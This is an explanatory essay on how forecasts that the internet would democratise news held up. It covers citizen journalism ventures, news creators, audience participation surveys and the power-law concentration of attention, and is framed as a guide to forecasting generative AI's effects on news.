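# What the record of social networks says about forecasting generative AI's effects on news and creative work

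## What did people mean when they said the internet would democratise news?

Between about 2003 and 2008, a handful of journalists, academics and consultants, most of them American, argued that the internet would democratise news, meaning that more people would be able to produce it or share in it. They reasoned that publishing had become cheaper because it now required a computer and a connection rather than a printing press or a broadcasting licence. They expected people outside the news companies to start reporting, commenting and checking facts, which would make the public better informed and the press more answerable to it.

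The argument developed around blogs, which are websites that one person can update in minutes, with the newest entry at the top. Writers later applied it to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which are company-run services that carry other people's work and decide how it is ranked and paid. People now make much the same argument about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request after training on large collections of existing work. The predictions about news are about twenty years old, so anyone can compare them with what happened. That is still much harder to do for the predictions about AI.

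"Democratise" combines claims about who can publish (entry), who is heard (attention), who is paid (income) and who sets the terms (control), and some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose a retired teacher in a town of 30,000 starts a blog about the town council. Starting it is free and takes an evening, and no editor can turn her down, so she has the entry that the optimists promised. But after six months only about forty people read each post, most of them already her friends. Her adverts earn a few dollars a month, while the newspaper reporter who used to sit through the same meetings drew a salary. She then sets up a Facebook page to find more readers, and a thousand people see each post until the company changes its ranking formula and the number drops to sixty. She has no control over the terms, can't find out why the number fell, and has nobody to appeal to.

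The internet plainly democratised entry into news in this town. Whether it democratised attention, income and control is doubtful at best, so two people who agree on every fact about the teacher could still disagree about whether it democratised news.

### How news worked around 2000

Clay Shirky (2010), a writer on technology who taught at New York University, compared twentieth-century news to a pipeline. Reporters and editors gathered facts and made stories at one end, print or broadcasting carried the stories, and the audience consumed them at the other end. The division between professionals and amateurs was almost total.

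Expensive equipment kept outsiders from publishing news, though starting a newspaper had once cost much less. James Gordon Bennett founded the New York Herald in 1835 with $500, about $10,400 in 2005 money, according to *Political Freedom Part 1*, a chapter of the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's 2006 book *The Wealth of Networks*. By 1850, faster presses and larger professional staffs had raised the cost of starting a paper of that kind to $100,000, or about $2.4 million in 2005 money.

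Access to American radio narrowed even faster. In the early 1920s churches, unions, shops and universities all held licences, and seventy-four colleges and universities ran stations by the end of 1922. The Department of Commerce barred amateurs from broadcasting news or music and favoured high-powered commercial stations when it assigned frequencies. In 1925 it stopped issuing licences, and commercial companies then bought out some of the religious and educational stations. One of the optimists' own central texts therefore included an example of a medium that was cheap to enter only at first.

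Advertising paid for most newspaper journalism, and readers contributed much less. In *We the Media* (2004), Dan Gillmor, a technology columnist at the San Jose Mercury News and an early blogger, reported that daily papers with little local competition had profit margins of 25 to 30 per cent or more in good years, and that local television stations could pass 50 per cent. Joshua Benton wrote in Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, that newspapers sold connections between department stores and people who needed clothes, and between the city council and people who cared what it did. Editors chose which stories made the front page and which got no space. By the time Gillmor wrote, eBay and Craigslist, which had no stake in journalism, were already competing for classified adverts.

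### From cheap publishing to a better press

The fall in the cost of publishing was the best supported part of the optimists' case. *We Media* (Bowman and Willis, 2003) noted that blogging software was often free and in many ways easier to use than email. It cited a Pew survey in which 7 per cent of American internet users, more than 8 million people, had created a blog, though estimates of the number of active blogs ranged from 500,000 to 1 million, so most of those people had evidently stopped. Benkler, in the chapter *Political Freedom Part 2*, wrote that the cost of speaking in a national political conversation had fallen by several orders of magnitude. The media scholar Jay Rosen made the same point in a manifesto, *The People Formerly Known as the Audience* (2006), telling media companies that blogs had given the public the press and podcasts had given it radio, with video on the way.

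It followed fairly directly that more people would then speak, and there were examples of this too. Bowman and Willis described OhmyNews, a South Korean site with more than 26,000 registered citizen reporters and an estimated 2 million readers a day. Before the Iraq war, the BBC asked its audience for photographs of anti-war marches because it could not send photographers to all of them, and it published the best. Gillmor was more guarded than his admirers. He wrote that anyone could now become a journalist "at little cost and, in theory, with global reach", but he also quoted a former newspaper editor, Tom Stites, who thought citizen journalism (news gathered and published by people who do not work as journalists) still belonged to "a rather narrow and very privileged slice of the polity". Benkler expected this inequality to shrink as computers got cheaper.

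Somebody then has to find the good material and read it. Short versions of the argument leave this out, and Rosen dismissed it. He imagined media people asking who would be left to listen if everyone spoke, and had the former audience reply that too many speakers was not its problem. That works as rhetoric, but it doesn't forecast whose work would get attention. Bowman and Willis borrowed Shirky's answer that broadcasters filter and then publish, whereas online communities publish and then filter, sorting the good from the mediocre. This describes a procedure but doesn't show that the sorting would ever turn up the retired teacher.

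Benkler accepted earlier research showing that links on the web follow a power law, in which a few sites receive a large share of the links and most receive almost none. But he argued that the sites in the middle matter, because people with a shared interest read each other and pass the best items up to larger sites, which pass some of them on to everyone.

Benkler's main example came from the 2004 presidential election. Sinclair, a company whose stations reached a quarter of American households, planned to show a film attacking John Kerry shortly before the vote. Nick Davis set up a boycott site on a Monday, a well-known political blog discussed the idea, and by Friday the site had drawn 300,000 visitors. The example is good but hand-picked, and Benkler wrote that it could not refute the power law. To know how often a new site gains an audience this way, one would also have to count the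 sites that reached nobody.

Proponents argued least for the step from more voices to a better informed public. Bowman and Willis came close to assuming it when they defined participatory journalism as the work of citizens who intend to provide the reliable, accurate information "that a democracy requires". That definition excludes rumour sites, so they can't serve as counterexamples. Bowman and Willis did acknowledge that whether the practice produced better journalism was a question "yet to be addressed by research", and they relied on the experience of reporters who blogged. Gillmor said only that citizen journalists "may help spark" a revival of the informed citizen.

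In *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), his book about how cheap communication lets people organise without organisations, Shirky called the change "the largest increase in expressive capability in the history of the human race", but he did not promise a good outcome. He expected the loss of professional control to be "bad for many of society's core institutions", and thought it was happening regardless. Slee (2008) quotes both passages in a blog review, also titled *Here Comes Everybody*, and complains that the enthusiast in Shirky keeps winning out over the observer.

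The optimists' favourite example of the internet making the press and politicians more accountable was the fall of Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the US Senate. In December 2002 Lott told a birthday party for Strom Thurmond, who had once run for president as a segregationist, that the country would have had fewer problems if Thurmond had won. Most news organisations let the remark pass. Bloggers, first liberal and then conservative, dug up similar episodes from Lott's past and kept writing about them for about a week, until the large outlets took up the story. Lott resigned as leader about a week later.

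Benkler thought the story would probably have died without the blogs, which seems right. He also reported that the large outlets dominated the coverage once they joined in, and that their reporters found material that hastened Lott's exit. Gillmor, in a book chapter called *The Gates Come Down*, conceded that bloggers could not have brought Lott down by themselves. Even the optimists' best example therefore depended on paid reporters to follow up what amateurs had noticed.

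Gillmor saw that it might become difficult to pay those reporters. He could imagine the advertising business collapsing, and he asked who would then fund long investigations or the lawyers to defend them. He thought such a collapse improbable, partly because "there will always be a demand for credible news and context". But demand for news does not guarantee that anyone can charge for it, and he did not show how they would.

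Bowman and Willis found a freelance journalist, Christopher Allbritton, who raised $14,334 from 320 readers to report from Iraq. But their list of what media companies stood to gain from participation included a "scalable virtual staff" of contributors, which would save the companies money without adding to the contributors' income.

In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler took free software as the model for peer production, his term for work that many people do together, choosing their own tasks without managers and mostly without wages. He thought volunteers had an advantage as watchdogs because they had no advertisers to lose, and he answered critics with the case of Diebold, a maker of voting machines. Activists and students had obtained the company's internal emails, analysed them and kept them online despite legal threats.

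Shirky was the bluntest about journalism as a profession. In a passage that RosenblumTV reproduced from his book, he compared journalists with the scribes who copied manuscripts before printing. Mass literacy ended the scribes' trade rather than turning everyone into a scribe, a process he called "mass amateurization". Benton thought Shirky was hopeful about the work journalists do and much less so about their pay.

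### From blogs to social networks

Bowman and Willis published in July 2003, before Facebook (2004), YouTube (2005) or Twitter (2006) existed. The tools Benkler lists as important are email, mailing lists, web pages, blogs, wikis and text messages. The later services made publishing easier in new ways. YouTube took over the cost of storing and sending video, Facebook offered writers an audience that already visited every day, and Twitter let anyone with a phone report an event in a sentence as it happened.

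People applied the older argument to social networks with little change. The Marginalian (2009), a culture blog, presented a talk by Shirky as a sign that top-down news was ending and told its readers to tweet about it. *Social Web Reshaping How Media Works*, an InternetNews report, says he told a San Jose audience that the rise of social media showed people want to produce and share as well as watch.

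Claims about the open web applied fairly well to social networks on the question of who could publish, but not on who controlled what readers saw. Bloggers decide what appears on their blogs and in what order, and other people decide whether to link to them. Benkler claimed that the new system had no obvious points of control, but said this depended on that arrangement. He warned that Google might grow powerful enough to become a "supernode" and bring back something like the mass-media model. On Facebook a single company ranks every post, so applying Benkler's conclusion there means dropping the condition he attached to it.

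### The sceptics

The sceptics disputed different steps in the argument. Andrew Keen, a former internet entrepreneur, argued in *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) that quality would fall because free work by untrained people would crowd out the paid experts who did it better. His argument depended on readers being unable or unwilling to tell the difference.

In a 2003 paper that Benkler cites, the political scientist Matthew Hindman and two colleagues found that among websites on issues such as abortion and gun control, a small fraction received the large majority of links. Hindman's book *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) argued more generally that it is easy to speak online but hard to be heard. Nicholas Carr, who wrote about business and technology, compared the people filling MySpace and Facebook with free material to sharecroppers, who work the land while the owner takes most of the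 proceeds. Slee similarly complained that Shirky was reluctant to "follow the money".

Benkler described several other critics' objections before answering them. Eli Noam, an economist, predicted that money would buy attention online as it had in the mass media. Neil Netanel, a law professor, doubted that volunteers could replace a press that had the money to pay investigators and fight lawsuits. Cass Sunstein, also a law professor, feared that each reader would assemble a private newspaper and that the shared public conversation would break up.

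Some of these objections conflict, as Benkler pointed out. Attention cannot be scattered across everyone's private newspapers if a few sites take most of the links. He also insisted that optimists and sceptics alike should compare the internet with the mass media people actually had in the twentieth century, not with a nation of pamphleteers that never existed.

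## Did ordinary people become producers of news?

Ordinary people did become producers of news, if that includes filming a flood, posting the video and arguing about it. Far fewer became reporters, meaning people who regularly find things out. The best-known sites for volunteer reporters mostly shrank or closed within about ten years. People who later built large news audiences on social platforms mostly comment on and explain stories that newsrooms broke.

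### Witnesses with phones

Gillmor ended the first chapter of *We the Media* with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Email lists carried some of the news before the mainstream press could, people at the scene posted photographs, and advice from a little-known Afghan-American writer spread online until large outlets picked it up. Gillmor presented this as a sign of what was coming. David Weinberger (2014), in *The invisible change in the news*, reread the chapter ten years later and thought that what Gillmor had found extraordinary had become "common as air", so people no longer noticed it.

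When bombs went off in London in July 2005, the BBC received more than 1,000 photographs, 20 amateur videos, 4,000 text messages and 20,000 emails within six hours, according to Richard Sambrook, who then ran its global news division. The next day's main evening bulletin opened with a report made entirely from viewers' video.

By 2013 international news channels routinely used footage shot by amateurs. *Amateur Footage* (2014), a study by Claire Wardle, Sam Dubberley and Pete Brown for Columbia University's Tow Center, examined more than 1,100 hours of output from eight of these channels. The channels used an average of 11 pieces of amateur footage a day, mainly when they had no pictures of their own. They labelled little of it as amateur and gave an on-screen credit to only 16 per cent.

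Sometimes an amateur's footage is the story. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and posted the video on Facebook that night. The Pulitzer board gave her a special citation the following year.

Weinberger went further and argued that citizens were now doing much of the most important journalism, but his example doesn't show that. He asked readers how they had heard about President Obama's statement on net neutrality that day, and where they had gone to have it explained. Ordinary people may well have passed the statement on and explained it better than the newspapers did, but the news came from the White House. Frazier's video is much better evidence for his claim, though it depended on her being on that street with a phone. A town can't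 rely on chance witnesses to find out what its council is spending.

### Volunteer newsrooms

The optimists had expected ordinary people to report news regularly, rather than only when they happened to witness an event, and several companies tried to organise this. OhmyNews came closest to succeeding. Oh Yeon-ho, a magazine journalist, started it in Seoul in February 2000 with 727 citizen reporters. By 2003 it was influential enough that South Korea's newly elected president, Roh Moo-hyun, gave it his first domestic press interview.

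Politics helped OhmyNews, since many younger Koreans distrusted the conservative dailies and wanted an alternative. Its several dozen paid staff also helped by editing and checking the volunteers' work and writing about a fifth of the articles. The site paid contributors small fees.

The company had trouble repeating this abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, put in about $11 million in 2006, and OhmyNews opened a Japanese edition that lasted roughly two years as a citizen news site. The English-language international edition gave up general news in 2010 because, its editors said, they couldn't properly check reports from all over the world. In South Korea, advertising wasn't covering the costs, and in 2009 Oh asked for 100,000 readers to pay 10,000 won (about $8) a month. The Korean site survived, with paying supporters and professional editors.

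Gillmor left the San Jose Mercury News at the start of 2005 and launched Bayosphere, a citizen journalism site for the San Francisco Bay Area. He gave it up in January 2006, writing that fewer people had taken part than he had hoped and that they had been less interested in working together.

Backfence, which ran neighbourhood news sites written by residents, then took over Bayosphere. It opened its first sites in the Virginia suburbs of Washington in 2005 and raised $3 million from investors, but closed all 13 sites in July 2007. Residents wrote too little to keep readers coming back, and the small audiences did not attract enough local advertising to pay the staff. Mark Potts, one of the founders, said afterwards that the idea could still work. He may be right about some towns, but although many people will write about a planning dispute on their own street, far fewer will cover every planning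 meeting unpaid.

CNN, the American news channel, launched iReport in August 2006 so that viewers could send in pictures and video, and close to a million people had registered by early 2012. In April 2007, Jamal Albarghouti, a student at Virginia Tech, recorded the sound of gunfire on his phone during the mass shooting there, and CNN broadcast the clip.

Weak checking was a problem here too. CNN let users publish on its iReport site without vetting and checked only what it wanted to put on air. In October 2008 an anonymous user posted a false report there that Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, had suffered a heart attack. Apple's shares dropped sharply before the company denied it.

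CNN's iReport ended in its original form mostly because other platforms were more convenient. People who filmed something remarkable were already posting it on Twitter, Facebook or Instagram, where their friends would see it. In late 2015 CNN stopped relying on uploads to its own site and started gathering posts that people had tagged on those platforms. People continued to share amateur footage as before.

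Lack of interest does not explain all of these failures. Bayosphere and Backfence had too few contributors, but OhmyNews International and iReport had plenty and struggled with the cost of checking submissions. Cheap publishing did not reduce that cost and probably raised it, because it brought in more material to check.

### News creators

The next large group of newcomers built audiences on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Researchers call them news creators or news influencers, meaning individuals who make news or commentary under their own names, mainly for social and video platforms. Most of the figures on them come from two research programmes.

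The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford publishes the Digital News Report, an annual survey of how people get news. The 2026 edition surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets. It therefore misses people who are offline, and in India and the African countries it over-represents young people, city dwellers and English speakers. It also relies on respondents' accounts of their own habits, which tend to be imperfect.

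In the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026), 27 per cent of respondents got information from news creators each week. The vast majority did so in Kenya and Nigeria, but only a minority did in Japan and the Netherlands.

The other programme belongs to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its newest figures, from an August 2025 survey, are in *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025). Twenty-one per cent of American adults said they regularly got news from people with a large following who often post about news or about political or social issues. The figure was 38 per cent among adults under 30 and 8 per cent among those aged 65 and over. The overall share was the same as a year earlier.

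Other evidence on young people is similar. In *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*, Matsa (2026) reported that 39 per cent of adults under 30 regularly got news on TikTok, up from 9 per cent in 2020. In France, the creator Hugo Travers, known as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28 per cent of people under 35, about twice as many as the television channel TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro.

Whether ordinary people became producers of news depends partly on whether news influencers are newcomers or journalists who changed employer. Pew Research Center's *America's News Influencers* (2024) sampled 500 influencers from five social media sites and analysed 104,786 of their posts from three periods in the summer of 2024. It found that 77 per cent had never been affiliated with a news organisation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Future of News* adds that 63 per cent were men, and that 27 per cent leaned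 right and 21 per cent left.

The Pew figure is the best evidence that news production spread well beyond professional journalists. But Pew sampled only people who already had at least 100,000 followers, so the figure leaves out everyone who tried to build an audience and fell short. Pew's definition of a news influencer is also broad enough to include campaigners who would never call themselves journalists, and the figure counts each influencer once, regardless of audience size.

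But many of the creators whom audiences name come from established media. Many of the top American creators in the Reuters Institute's survey are former television anchors, such as Tucker Carlson and Don Lemon. In Turkey many are journalists who can no longer work freely in the mainstream media. In Germany and the Nordic countries respondents often named journalists and presenters who still work for established organisations and have learned to present to a phone camera. This is consistent with Pew's 77 per cent, because most people in the field can be outsiders even if many of its biggest names learned the trade and found their first audience on television.

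Some newcomers have also reached the top, including Travers and Aaron Parnas, a 26-year-old former securities litigator with more than 5 million TikTok followers.

Creators have mostly not replaced established news so far. Even among people who use creators, few say that creators meet most or all of their news needs. The share of all respondents who say so is 33 per cent in Kenya, 26 per cent in Thailand, 23 per cent in Peru and 15 per cent in the United States. Only 3 per cent of Americans and about 7 per cent of Kenyans get all their news from creators. The Reuters Institute concludes that creators mostly supplement the news by explaining it and reacting to it.

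That seems right as a description of what people use creators for. But asking people about their needs can't show whether creators also take time and advertising away from the organisations whose stories they discuss.

The case for creators is strongest where the established press is not free. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, estimates that the government controls around 90 per cent of Turkey's national media, and the five creators whom Turkish respondents named most often all criticise the government. Dhruv Rathee and Ravish Kumar, the two most-mentioned creators in India, are also known for criticising their government. In Peru, streamers broadcast the views of rural and indigenous protesters who felt that the main channels ignored them. Benkler argues that critics should compare the internet with the mass media people actually had, and this applies especially in such places.

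### Who finds things out

People can produce news by adding facts or by passing them on, and several research teams have tried to separate the two by tracing stories to their source. *How News Happens* (2010), the classic American study of this kind, by Pew's Project for Excellence in Journalism, collected everything that 53 Baltimore news outlets, including local blogs and news websites, put out in one week of July 2009 and followed six major stories through it. It found no new information in 83 per cent of the items on those stories. Of the items that did contain new information, 95 per cent came from traditional media, chiefly newspapers, and about 4 per cent came from new media outlets.

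The Baltimore study covered only one week in one city, early in the spread of social networks. It also credited each fact to the outlet that first published it, so it didn't count residents who tipped off reporters. It did find that government officials, particularly the police, had initiated most of the stories, so even professional journalists were often relaying announcements.

*Who's Producing Local Journalism?* (2019), by Jessica Mahone, Philip Napoli and colleagues at Duke University, examined more than 16,000 stories from outlets in 100 randomly chosen American communities. Newspapers made up about a quarter of the outlets but produced nearly 60 per cent of the original stories that were about the community and dealt with a basic civic need such as health, education or emergencies. Online-only outlets produced only a small share.

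*The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), by Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud, traced news stories most thoroughly. It covered everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million items. Software grouped the articles by event, found the first one on each, and compared the wording of every later article with what had already appeared. A quarter of stories appeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, and only about a third of the content was original.

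The French study sampled no amateurs, so it can't show how much citizens contributed. It found that most of what professional outlets put online was copied, so even inside newsrooms only a small group does original reporting. It also found that outlets publishing original work tended to draw more viewers, which is some reason to keep producing it.

Volunteers have done much better at assembling news than at gathering it. Wikipedia, the most successful case of peer production, forbids original research and requires contributors to cite published sources, so its articles on breaking events, which are often very good, rest on other people's reporting. Wikinews, a sister project that opened in 2004 and allowed original reporting, has always been much smaller.

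Some amateurs did become investigators. Eliot Higgins was an unemployed blogger in Leicester in 2012 when he began identifying weapons in videos from the Syrian war. In 2014 he founded Bellingcat, which traced the missile launcher that shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine to a Russian military brigade. Higgins had no training in journalism and started with only a computer and other people's footage, so he is close to what the optimists had in mind. But Bellingcat soon had a paid staff, because that kind of work takes months.

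Nick Shirley, a 24-year-old American YouTuber, is harder to classify. In December 2025 he published a video alleging fraud at childcare centres run by Somalis in Minnesota. It drew more than 100 million views, Vice President J. D. Vance promoted it, and federal investigations followed, although evidence for the allegations was limited. Shirley went out with a camera and made new allegations, which is more than most commentators do. Whether that counts as reporting depends on how much checking reporting requires.

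Measuring how often creators break stories is harder than measuring how often newspapers do. Pew's researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to sort their sample's posts by topic, but topic labels do not show how many posts contained a new fact. The belief that creators rarely break news therefore rests more on surveys and close reading of prominent accounts than on a count like the one in Baltimore.

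### Posting less and watching more

Rosen's manifesto had announced that the audience was no longer passive. Bell and Chaplin (2025), in *Jay Rosen on the Digital Revolution That Wasn’t*, a podcast on which Rosen discussed what went wrong, suggest that the people he described have become an audience again. They cite a Financial Times analysis that described social media as having become "less social", partly because the platforms' algorithms favour watching over talking.

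The newspaper had reported in October 2025 on surveys by the research firm GWI of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. The share who said they used social platforms to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet people had fallen by more than a quarter since 2014.

The Reuters Institute's 2023 Digital News Report classed 22 per cent of respondents as active participants, meaning that they post or comment on news, and found that 47 per cent did not take part at all. In Britain and the United States, the active share had fallen by more than ten percentage points since 2016. Active participants were more likely to be male, well educated and strongly partisan.

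Even at its height, public posting was very uneven. Pew researchers found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of that group's tweets, and that the typical user posted about twice a month. Anyone with an account can produce news, but the number of accounts greatly overstates how many people do.

Still, many people share and discuss news. In *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?*, Emily Tomasik and Elisa Shearer (2026) report that 26 per cent of adults surveyed in the second half of 2025 had publicly posted, shared or commented on news in the past week, a far larger share than ever kept a blog. A partly overlapping 45 per cent had liked or saved posts about news, and 56 per cent had chatted about news or shared it privately. In a separate survey that December, Pew Research Center found that 72 per cent of adults often or sometimes got local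 news from other residents, up from 66 per cent in 2018.

Neither survey asked whether private talk had replaced public posting. It probably did to some extent, as conversations moved into group chats. If so, the retired teacher may still be telling people what happened at the council meeting, but in a message to thirty neighbours that researchers won't count.

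## Did audiences spread out, or gather around a few?

Audiences left the newspapers and broadcasters that used to dominate the news and gathered around a small fraction of the many more people who now publish. Today's leaders are each weaker than the old television networks were, but attention overall is very unequal, and the typical post gets almost none. Feeds such as TikTok's have probably given unknown people a better chance of one big success, but they don't seem to have made the overall division of attention more equal.

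Audiences gather around a few sources even when publishing is cheap. This is because people's reading and viewing time grows much more slowly than the number of posts, and people choose partly by looking at what others have chosen.

### How free choice produces stars

Bloggers were already complaining about an "A-list" when Shirky (2003), in *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality*, argued that one could form without anyone behaving badly. He imagined a thousand people who each name ten favourite blogs. If every blog is equally likeable and people choose independently, the votes come out nearly even. But if each choice makes the same choice slightly more likely for the next person, early leads grow, whether people trust others' taste or just want to read what their friends read.

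In a version of Pólya's urn, a standard probability model, two equally good blogs start with one reader each, and each new reader picks a blog with a probability equal to its current share of the readers. The split eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle at any value. There is a 50 per cent chance that one of the blogs ends up with at least three quarters of the readers, and a 20 per cent chance that one ends up with at least 90 per cent. If a thousand readers each chose by coin toss instead, a split as uneven as 75 to 25 would almost never happen.

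Shirky had data on 433 blogs, ranked by how many other sites linked to them. The top 12 had 20 per cent of the links and the top 50 had half. The average blog had 31 links, but two thirds of the blogs fell below that average, and the median blog had 15.

### What more entry does to the numbers

In the simplest power law, the voice at rank r gets attention in proportion to 1/r, so second place gets half as much as first and tenth place gets a tenth. With 1,000 voices, the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/1,000 is about 7.49, so the leader gets 1/7.49 of all attention, or 13 per cent. The top ten voices, which are the top 1 per cent, get 2.93/7.49, or 39 per cent.

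With 100,000 voices the sum is about 12.09. The top ten still add up to 2.93, now only 24 per cent of the total. But the top 1 per cent is now 1,000 voices, which add up to 7.49, or 62 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that the public has a million hours to spend in each case.

| Number of voices | Leader's share | Top ten's share | Top 1 per cent's share | Hours for the middle-ranked voice |
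|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 39% | 39% | 267 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 30% | 53% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 24% | 62% | under 2 |

More entry reduces each leader's share but makes the overall distribution more unequal. The top ten lost more than a third of their share and 99,000 newcomers now hold 38 per cent between them, but the middle-ranked voice went from 267 hours of attention to less than two. Optimists and sceptics can both find support in these figures, so a claim that attention became more concentrated is unclear unless it specifies the top ten or the top 1 per cent.

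Real distributions differ in how steeply they fall. A more general rule makes attention at rank r proportional to 1/r^s, where the exponent s sets the steepness. With 100,000 voices, the top 1 per cent get about 34 per cent of attention if the exponent is 0.8, and about 85 per cent if it is 1.2. Links to the blogs Shirky studied fell off less steeply at the top than his 1/r rule implies. The top 12 blogs had 20 per cent of the links, compared with about 47 per cent under the rule.

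*Power Laws, Blogs, Newspapers and Movies*, a technical reply to the essay, recommended plotting such data with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) found that the steepness of the income distribution also varied on Patreon, a service through which fans pay creators, depending on the social platform a creator used and the year.

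In the simplest models of this process, which go back to a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, new voices keep arriving, and some choices copy earlier ones while the rest go to newcomers or are random. Among the leaders, the exponent roughly equals the share of choices that people make by copying. In these models, Shirky is technically right that any tendency towards agreement, "however small", can create a power law, but if people rarely copy one another, the slope is so gentle that the power law hardly matters.

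### Do the winners deserve it?

Shirky thought the inequality among blogs was mostly fair. Starting a blog was free, and a top blogger who stopped writing would soon lose their popularity. No sharp line separated the top bloggers from those ranked just below them. They owed their position to links from hundreds of separate people, which he thought would be hard to fake. But he expected things to get worse, because most new readers would go to the top blogs, and he conceded that some equally talented bloggers were getting far less traffic.

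It is hard to tell how much of a star's success is due to merit, because we can observe only one version of history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this by running the same music market several times. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it.

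The website assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the social condition also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. Downloads in the independent group measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who couldn't see others' choices.

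In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. In one version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, visitors to the social worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top, and downloads were even more unequal.

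Different songs also became hits in different worlds, and the results varied more between worlds in the version with the ranked column. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a later New York Times Magazine article, Duncan Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in the independent group, first in one social world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

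This result weakens Shirky's argument about approval. Hundreds of links to a blog are not hundreds of independent judgements if the later linkers could see the earlier links. Much of a blog's popularity can be luck even if every link is sincere. The experiment used only a few dozen songs and let each person take part only once, but Salganik and colleagues thought that influence is far stronger in real markets, where there is marketing and press coverage. The experiment suggests that forecasters can be confident there will be stars but should be much less confident about who they will be.

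Shirky also thought that nobody could flatten the distribution without forcing hundreds of thousands of bloggers to change their links. That was reasonable for blogs, which had no central ranking, but whoever decides the order of a list can change the outcome without forcing anyone. In a 2014 experiment, *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, people recommended stories from lists that the researchers ordered in different ways. When the order was random for each person, recommendations followed the stories' appeal. Putting the most recently recommended stories first made the distribution of recommendations only slightly more unequal. Sorting by popularity made it much more unequal, because the order practically stopped changing after 50 people had taken part.

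### Links, visits and tweets

The obvious objection in 2003 was that people don't all read from one big list. Henry Copeland, who ran a company called Blogads that sold advertising on blogs, raised it two days after Shirky's essay appeared. In *Power laws and the blogospheres*, Copeland (2003) accepted that 5 per cent of blogs would probably always get half the traffic, but denied that there was a single blogosphere. A blog that is tiny in the national ranking could still be the most important one for beekeepers or for people in one town.

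Some evidence supported this. David Pennock and colleagues had found in 2002 that links were spread much more evenly within some categories of website, such as university home pages, than over the web as a whole. In politics, however, the concentration in Hindman's 2003 paper appeared even within single issues such as gun control, so splitting the audience by interest produced several steep rankings instead of one.

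Links are only a stand-in for readers, so in *The Myth of Digital Democracy* Hindman turned to records of web visits. News and media sites received about 3 per cent of American web visits, and political sites roughly 0.1 per cent. He also found that online audiences were at least as concentrated as those of most traditional media.

In *Less of the Same*, a 2011 study for the US Federal Communications Commission, Hindman looked for local news sites in the hundred largest television markets. He found 1,074, only 17 of which were new ventures unconnected to a newspaper or broadcaster. In a typical market, all the local news sites together received less than half of one per cent of page views. The study could easily have missed very small sites, such as the retired teacher's blog. But if hundreds of such blogs had found a sizeable local audience, it should have picked up some of them.

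Social networks might have changed this by letting readers pass good posts along, as Benkler had hoped. In *Who Says What to Whom on Twitter* (2011), Shaomei Wu, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, then at Yahoo Research, used Twitter users' lists of other accounts to identify 20,000 "elite" accounts belonging to celebrities, media outlets, organisations and bloggers. Nieman Lab reported that these accounts, about 0.05 per cent of users, produced about half of what people on Twitter received. The study counted tweets that reached people's timelines, whether or not anyone read them.

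Wu and colleagues also found some support for Benkler's view. A good deal of what the media published reached ordinary users through other people who passed it on. Many people therefore helped distribute the news, though most of the original material still came from a few accounts.

Five years later, Zhu and Lerman (2016), in *Attention Inequality in Social Media*, found that the top 20 per cent of Twitter users had more than 96 per cent of all followers and 93 per cent of retweets. They also saw the process that Shirky had described. Users who were often mentioned and retweeted were more likely to gain followers, and users who got little attention were likely to lose them.

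*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It covers eight collections of posts from X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and Gab, a very loosely moderated network. The largest contained 87 million posts on X about the war in Ukraine, and the longest-running followed YouTube channels on current events from 2006 to the end of 2024. The researchers divided each collection into five-day windows and measured how unequally posts, likes and comments were distributed among accounts.

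Inequality was high in nearly every window and mostly changed little over time. Attention, measured by likes and comments, was more concentrated than posting. Concentration rose in some cases, such as posts about the COP26 climate conference, and fell in others.

Pecile and colleagues conclude that inequality is built into systems in which many posts compete for limited attention, and isn't an accident of algorithms. That is plausible, but their data can't separate the two causes. Collections from the same platform resembled one another whatever the topic, which suggests that a platform's design affects how unequal it is. The level of inequality could also stay stable while the accounts at the top constantly change. Because the study represented each account by its median post in each window, an obscure account with one enormous hit would still look obscure, and critics of the power-law story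 often have such accounts in mind.

Benkler's question about the right comparison matters here too. In 1980 about 52 million Americans watched one of the three big networks' evening newscasts. By the mid-2020s fewer than 20 million did, although the population had grown by half. No news creator has a position close to the one those three programmes held together, so by the top-three measure, attention to news has spread out a great deal.

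Newspapers are a harder case. The United States had roughly 1,500 daily papers around 2000, and most were the only one in their city. Distance protected them, since people in Ohio couldn't easily read a Seattle paper. Online, each paper competed with every other source in the country, so the hundreds of middling papers lost a protection that had nothing to do with readers' tastes, and that the local blogs expected to benefit had never had.

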